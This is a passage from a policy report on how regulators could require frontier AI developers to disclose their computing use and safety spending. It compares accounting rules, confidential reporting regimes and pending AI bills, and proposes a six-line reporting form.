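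Investor groups oppose the SEC's proposed move away from quarterly reporting. The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute warned that the change would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, 2026). Keep It Quarterly, the website of a campaign against the proposal, counts more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed, according to an Ohio State University tracker (*200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'*, 2026). Many of those letters came through a campaign, so the percentage is weak evidence of what investors in general think. A group of Wharton professors concluded that the SEC had overstated the proposal's benefits and understated its harms (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital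 Formation?*, 2026).

The change was still a proposal in late November. The campaign expects the SEC to go ahead, and in July the FASB's chair was already planning for a half-yearly option (Cohn, 2026, *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting*). For the next few years, the realistic aim at the SEC may therefore be to keep the existing quarterly figures.

AI companies have said little publicly about segment rules. In September, Anthropic proposed that developers publish how they divide their computing power, but outside their financial accounts, where auditors would not check the figures and the disclosure would raise no securities-law concerns.

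### Competitors, auditors and the public

While the FASB was drafting the 2023 amendment, some companies told it that disclosing segment expenses would show competitors their costs and margins. The board acknowledged the concern but went ahead with the requirement. It also refused to let companies combine expenses into broader groups, which some had requested partly for competitive reasons.

The concern is stronger for some of the six changes than for others. Reporting capital expenditure by segment would reveal little, because rivals already count data centres from satellite photographs and permits. Reporting revenue and inference cost together would be more damaging. The invented company earns $4 billion from its own models and spends $2 billion running them for customers. If it had to publish both numbers, a large customer would know that it could bargain over half the price. Publishing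 only the combined $6 billion of inference would hide this and still let a regulator compare development with everything else. Delaying publication by a year would also help, since prices and models change quickly, but it would make the early warning less useful.

OpenAI and the private Chinese developers would see these figures from Anthropic without publishing their own. The same unfairness already applies to the rest of Anthropic's accounts, and it will shrink if OpenAI lists in 2027.

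Auditors could easily check capital expenditure against invoices and machines. A breakdown of computing by use would be harder to audit, because it depends on rules for shared machines and on logs that an engineer can relabel. ASU 2024-03 lets companies use estimates, so a rule wouldn't need perfect logs. Safety spending would be harder still, since an auditor can confirm that a job ran and still have no standard for deciding whether it was safety work. The SEC could avoid much of the difficulty by putting such figures outside the audited accounts, where auditors only check that they don't contradict those accounts, but the figures would be less reliable.

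In the debate on private credit, FASB member Marsha Hunt said that every new disclosure costs money, even at companies where the item is immaterial, so she wanted the requirement to apply only where it matters. Her reasoning supports applying the computing and safety rules to perhaps a dozen developers instead of several thousand listed companies.

The last objection is that the FASB writes standards to help investors and lenders decide where to put their money. The FASB also notes that a company's present shareholders bear most of the cost of reporting. On that view, a regulator who wants to know about catastrophic risk should obtain and pay for the information some other way. The objection doesn't apply to capital expenditure, unallocated costs or AI revenue, which investors want to know about for their own reasons. But it is nearly decisive against a separate line for safety spending,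 at least if the FASB has to write the rule.

Congress isn't bound by the same purpose and has used company reporting for public ends before. In 1975, after the oil embargo, it directed the SEC to ensure that oil and gas producers followed common accounting practices, so the government could build a reliable energy database. The FASB issued its first oil and gas standard two years later. In 2010, Congress required mining companies to report safety violations to the SEC. Form 10-K annual reports still include a mine safety item, though it doesn't apply to most companies.

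The same 2010 law made companies trace certain minerals whose sale funds war in central Africa. A federal appeals court later struck down the part that made companies state that their products had not been found "conflict free", ruling that it violated their freedom of speech. A law requiring a developer to report a dollar amount under a stated definition would probably be more likely to survive a similar challenge than one requiring it to describe its own models as unsafe.

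## Requiring spending reports to an AI regulator

Congress could also leave company accounts as they are and require AI developers to report their computing and safety spending directly to a government body. Such a law wouldn't depend on what a chief executive reads each month or on what matters to investors, and it could cover OpenAI before it lists its shares.

### What direct reports would fix and what they would lose

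A reporting law can apply to every developer above a certain size, whoever owns it, but it could cover private Chinese developers such as DeepSeek only if they did business in the country that passed it. The regulator can also choose the units, and using chip-hours would avoid the price differences that make Anthropic's computing bill a poor guide to how many chips it uses.

The reports can also stay confidential, which matters more for computing than for most business data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report how much of their internal AI use goes to the models that do research, engineering and other sensitive work. It warns that public news of a large shift of computing towards internal use could push rivals to speed up their own research, and recommends that developers publish summaries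 and give the details to regulators, or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) proposes that developers tell only the government how much computing their current and planned training runs use. Information about risks would also go to independent experts and other participating developers.

Confidential reports would limit outside scrutiny. Outsiders could match Anthropic's short-term computing bill with the payments from SpaceX's "Customer B" because both companies had published their figures. If they had reported the figures to an agency instead, only the agency could have made the comparison. The public also would not know if the agency saw a developer cut its safety work and did nothing.

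A confidential report doesn't automatically come with an auditor's opinion, and investors can't sue over a false figure they never saw. Lying would still be risky for the developer, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. But a lie would be harder to discover, because the journalists, investors and former employees who often catch false figures in public accounts wouldn't have the report.

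### Utilities, banks and private funds

American regulators already collect financial reports of this kind from other industries.

| | Electric utilities (Form 1) | Banks (call report) | Private funds (Form PF) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who files | Large utilities under federal regulation | Insured banks, listed or not | Fund advisers, from $150 million in private funds under the 2011 rule |
| Main contents | Costs, sorted into numbered accounts | Loans by type, deposits, income | Fund size, borrowing, exposure to lenders |
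| How often | Yearly | Quarterly | Yearly, or quarterly for the largest hedge fund advisers |
| Public? | Yes | Almost entirely | No, but the SEC publishes totals |
| Who checks | An independent accountant certifies the main schedules | The finance chief and directors sign, and examiners visit | SEC examiners |

The utility system is the furthest from the management approach. Since the 1930s federal regulators have prescribed the accounts that utilities use, so every utility records fuel for its steam plants in account 501, regardless of how its managers organise the business. Form 1 has a schedule for research and development, which utilities divide by purpose, such as generation, transmission and the environment. The regulator can also update the accounts, as it did in 2023 when it added new ones for wind, solar and energy storage equipment and for computer hardware and software.

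Fixed accounts work for utilities partly because regulators use them to set electricity prices. A utility that records a cost in the wrong place may charge customers too much, and someone will probably object at a rate hearing. Regulators don't set the prices of Claude or ChatGPT, so an AI regulator would have to find another use for detailed accounts or require far fewer line items.

Bank call reports got their name in the nineteenth century, when national banks reported whenever the Comptroller of the Currency, their federal supervisor, called for figures. From 1869 the Comptroller could choose a date that had already passed, so banks couldn't adjust their books for it. An AI regulator could likewise request spending figures for a period that had already ended. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research computing covered one week in July. A developer that knew in advance which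 week would be measured could move safety jobs into it.

Confidential reports can be useful. Economists at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury used data from Form PF, which Congress ordered after the 2008 financial crisis, to study how hedge funds sold government bonds in March 2020. But outsiders can't tell when a firm fails to file a confidential report. In 2018 the SEC penalised 13 advisers $75,000 each for repeatedly failing to file Form PF, some for years.

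The SEC's compromise for private funds is to publish only totals, which would work badly for AI. Each SEC total covers thousands of funds, but perhaps a dozen developers would file the AI report. If two of them used most of the computing, each could subtract its own figure from the total and closely estimate the other's.

### What AI rules ask for now

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers that developers should have to implement and publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will handle severe risks. Most reporting duties follow from that requirement, and none of them involves reporting an amount of money.

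| Rule | Computing | Safety | Money amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Operations used in training, training time, energy use | Tests and risk measures for the most capable models | None |
| California's SB 53 | Only a threshold for coverage | Framework, incident reports, regular summaries of risk from internal use | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only a threshold for coverage | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
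| US rule proposed in 2024, never adopted | Large training runs and clusters | Results of safety tests, security measures | None |

The EU rule requires the most disclosure about computing. A developer of a general-purpose model must document the figures in the table and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks if training passes 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the law presumes a model could pose "systemic risk". But the count covers only the computing behind one model, so it leaves out experiments on models that the developer never releases. Those experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

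The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers comes closest to addressing safety spending. Signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money and computing. The code sets no amount and doesn't require companies to report how much they provide.

California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places extra duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what the summaries should include about how a company uses the models, so a developer could report the computing involved but isn't required to. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that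 California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The frontier AI bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The governor and legislature later agreed to replace this with a revenue test like California's. New York's AI office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has long experience reading confidential financial reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

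The 2024 federal proposal would have produced the best computing data. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, wanted quarterly reports from any company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. Companies would also have reported any tightly connected cluster of chips with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that limit would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. The proposal was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The bureau never issued a final rule.

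### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal bills under consideration in early December 2026. It lists no duty to report spending in any of them, though each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could receive such reports.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced (2026) on 23 July, came closest to requiring such reports. The text, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts a company pays or incurs for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however it records them in its accounts. This definition avoids most of the problems that buying, leasing and renting cause when comparing company accounts.

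It would also produce different figures from the accounts. The invented company's AI laboratory costs $15 billion a year, including $5 billion of depreciation on the $30 billion of chips it bought on the first day. On a natural reading of the definition, the company would count the chips when it paid for them and ignore the depreciation. Its development expenditure would be $40 billion in the first year and $10 billion in the second, while the accounts would show $15 billion in both. The definition also counts evaluation and security together with training, so readers couldn't tell from the total how much went to safety.

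The July bill used this figure to decide which developers it covered. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive developers' registrations and could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and expenditure. A developer near the expenditure threshold would have to calculate its total anyway, so adding the amount to its registration would take almost no extra work. But the Under Secretary's rulemaking power is narrow, and Congress would probably have to write that requirement into the bill. According to PolicyRisk, developers could redact their public reports on new models but would have to give the Under Secretary the full versions, so a confidential channel would already exist. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive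 of the three.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The application would be a natural place to report the computing used for that model. It would suit safety spending less well, because safety research benefits many models and a developer could list the same project in every application.

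The SAFE AI Act would provide the strongest basis for collecting spending data. The outline in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) covers safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, and the discussion draft that followed on 2 December goes further. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and obey limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". To enforce a limit on computing, CAISI would need regular figures on how each developer divides its chips. It would also have government evaluators inside the companies who could look at the records. However, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, the duties would start in the second half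 of 2028. OpenAI's first public accounts may well appear sooner.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Without such a clause, New York or California could require spending reports even if a new federal law did not.

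*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a related plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. The plan appeared while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers. Clayton chaired the SEC when its staff questioned Alphabet about YouTube, so he knows how much a company can leave out of its segment note.

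### A six-line form

A regulator can follow computing and safety without hundreds of accounts. The form below would cover a full year, and developers could also file its first four lines every quarter. The answers shown are for the invented company. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Line | What goes on it | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AI chips available | Average number the developer could use, in H100 equivalents, with the owner of any rented chips. Chips it rents to others don't count. | 800,000 owned, 200,000 rented |
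| 2. Serving users | Running models for customers, free users and the company's own products | 3.4 billion chip-hours, $5.0 billion |
| 3. Development | Every other use, including training, experiments, staff use and idle time | 5.3 billion chip-hours, $7.9 billion |
| 4. Safety computing | Jobs run mainly to find, measure or reduce harm from AI. Training a model for release goes on line 3. | 0.07 billion chip-hours, $0.1 billion |
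| 5. Safety staff and contracts | Pay of people who spend most of their time on such work, and fees to outside testers | $150 million |
| 6. Filters and security | Misuse filters and protection of model weights, as two amounts, without computing | $250 million and $200 million |

Line 1 counts rented chips under the tenant so that SpaceX and Anthropic don't both report the same machines. Line 3 includes idle time and line 4 has a narrow definition because a developer could otherwise hide training in either line. A developer could still describe safety work done during ordinary training in a short note, without giving an amount.

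The amounts on lines 2 to 4 should reconcile with audited accounts. The invented company's total is $13 billion. The laboratory accounts for $8 billion, recorded as research and development expense, and the other $5 billion is in the costs of the company's cloud and advertising units. The laboratory's share includes $5 billion of depreciation, which cannot exceed the $9 billion of research and development depreciation that the company will publish under the FASB's 2024 expense rule. A private developer would also need audited accounts, which OpenAI already has.

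The regulator could also use chip-hours to check the report. A million chips running all year supply 8.76 billion chip-hours, which is close to the sum of lines 2 to 4. Dividing $13 billion by 8.76 billion gives about $1.48 per chip-hour. If a developer reported 40 cents, it would have left out costs or inflated its hours, and the regulator could ask which. The regulator could also ask the owners named on line 1 to confirm how many chips they had supplied.

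The company's financial auditor could check the dollar amounts but probably not whether a job was safety work. A technical reviewer could check that by sampling jobs at random from the computing logs, much as Dean and Larsen suggest for projects outside capability research. Developers may soon have suitable reviewers, because the White House has given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The finance chief and a director should sign the form, as they do at banks, so that someone senior has to ask how staff calculated the numbers.

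### Burden, leaks and figures nobody uses

The burden looks small. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2024 that its rule would cover at most 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, roughly the work of two or three people. The six-line form would take more work at first, since some developers don't label computing jobs by purpose, but a developer that spends billions of dollars on chips has its own reasons to track how its chips are used. A high threshold would exempt universities and start-ups.

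Leaks are a more serious worry. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, who said that a federal bill's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's EDGAR database, stole company results before publication and traded on them. Charnock and colleagues note that competitors could learn of a new training run from computing figures long before the model's release.

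Kolt and colleagues would therefore send such information only to a body that can keep it secure, understand it, act on it and stay independent of the companies. The form can also limit the damage from a theft. It contains no data centre addresses, model designs or future training plans, so a rival that stole it would learn only one quarter's chip total and how it was divided, weeks after the quarter ended. Competitors would still be interested in that, but Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the chip totals.

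The hardest objection to answer is that nobody would use the figures. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. If a developer reported using 0.8% of its computing on safety, the regulator would have no standard for calling that too little. If the regulator set one, developers would relabel other computing jobs as safety work to meet it.

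Even without such a standard, the computing lines would show which developers a law covers and, if Congress allowed a limit on inputs, whether a company had obeyed it. The safety lines are more useful as a reason to ask questions. If line 4 halved while line 3 doubled, the regulator could ask the head of safety which projects had stopped and compare the answer with the company's published framework. A law could require the regulator to ask in such cases, which would make the figures harder to ignore.

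The safety lines, 4 to 6, don't need the same secrecy, so the regulator could publish them for each company once a year and keep the first three lines confidential. It would have to publish line 4 either in chip-hours or as a share of the developer's computing, but not both, because anyone could then divide one by the other and recover the total that the regulator is keeping confidential.
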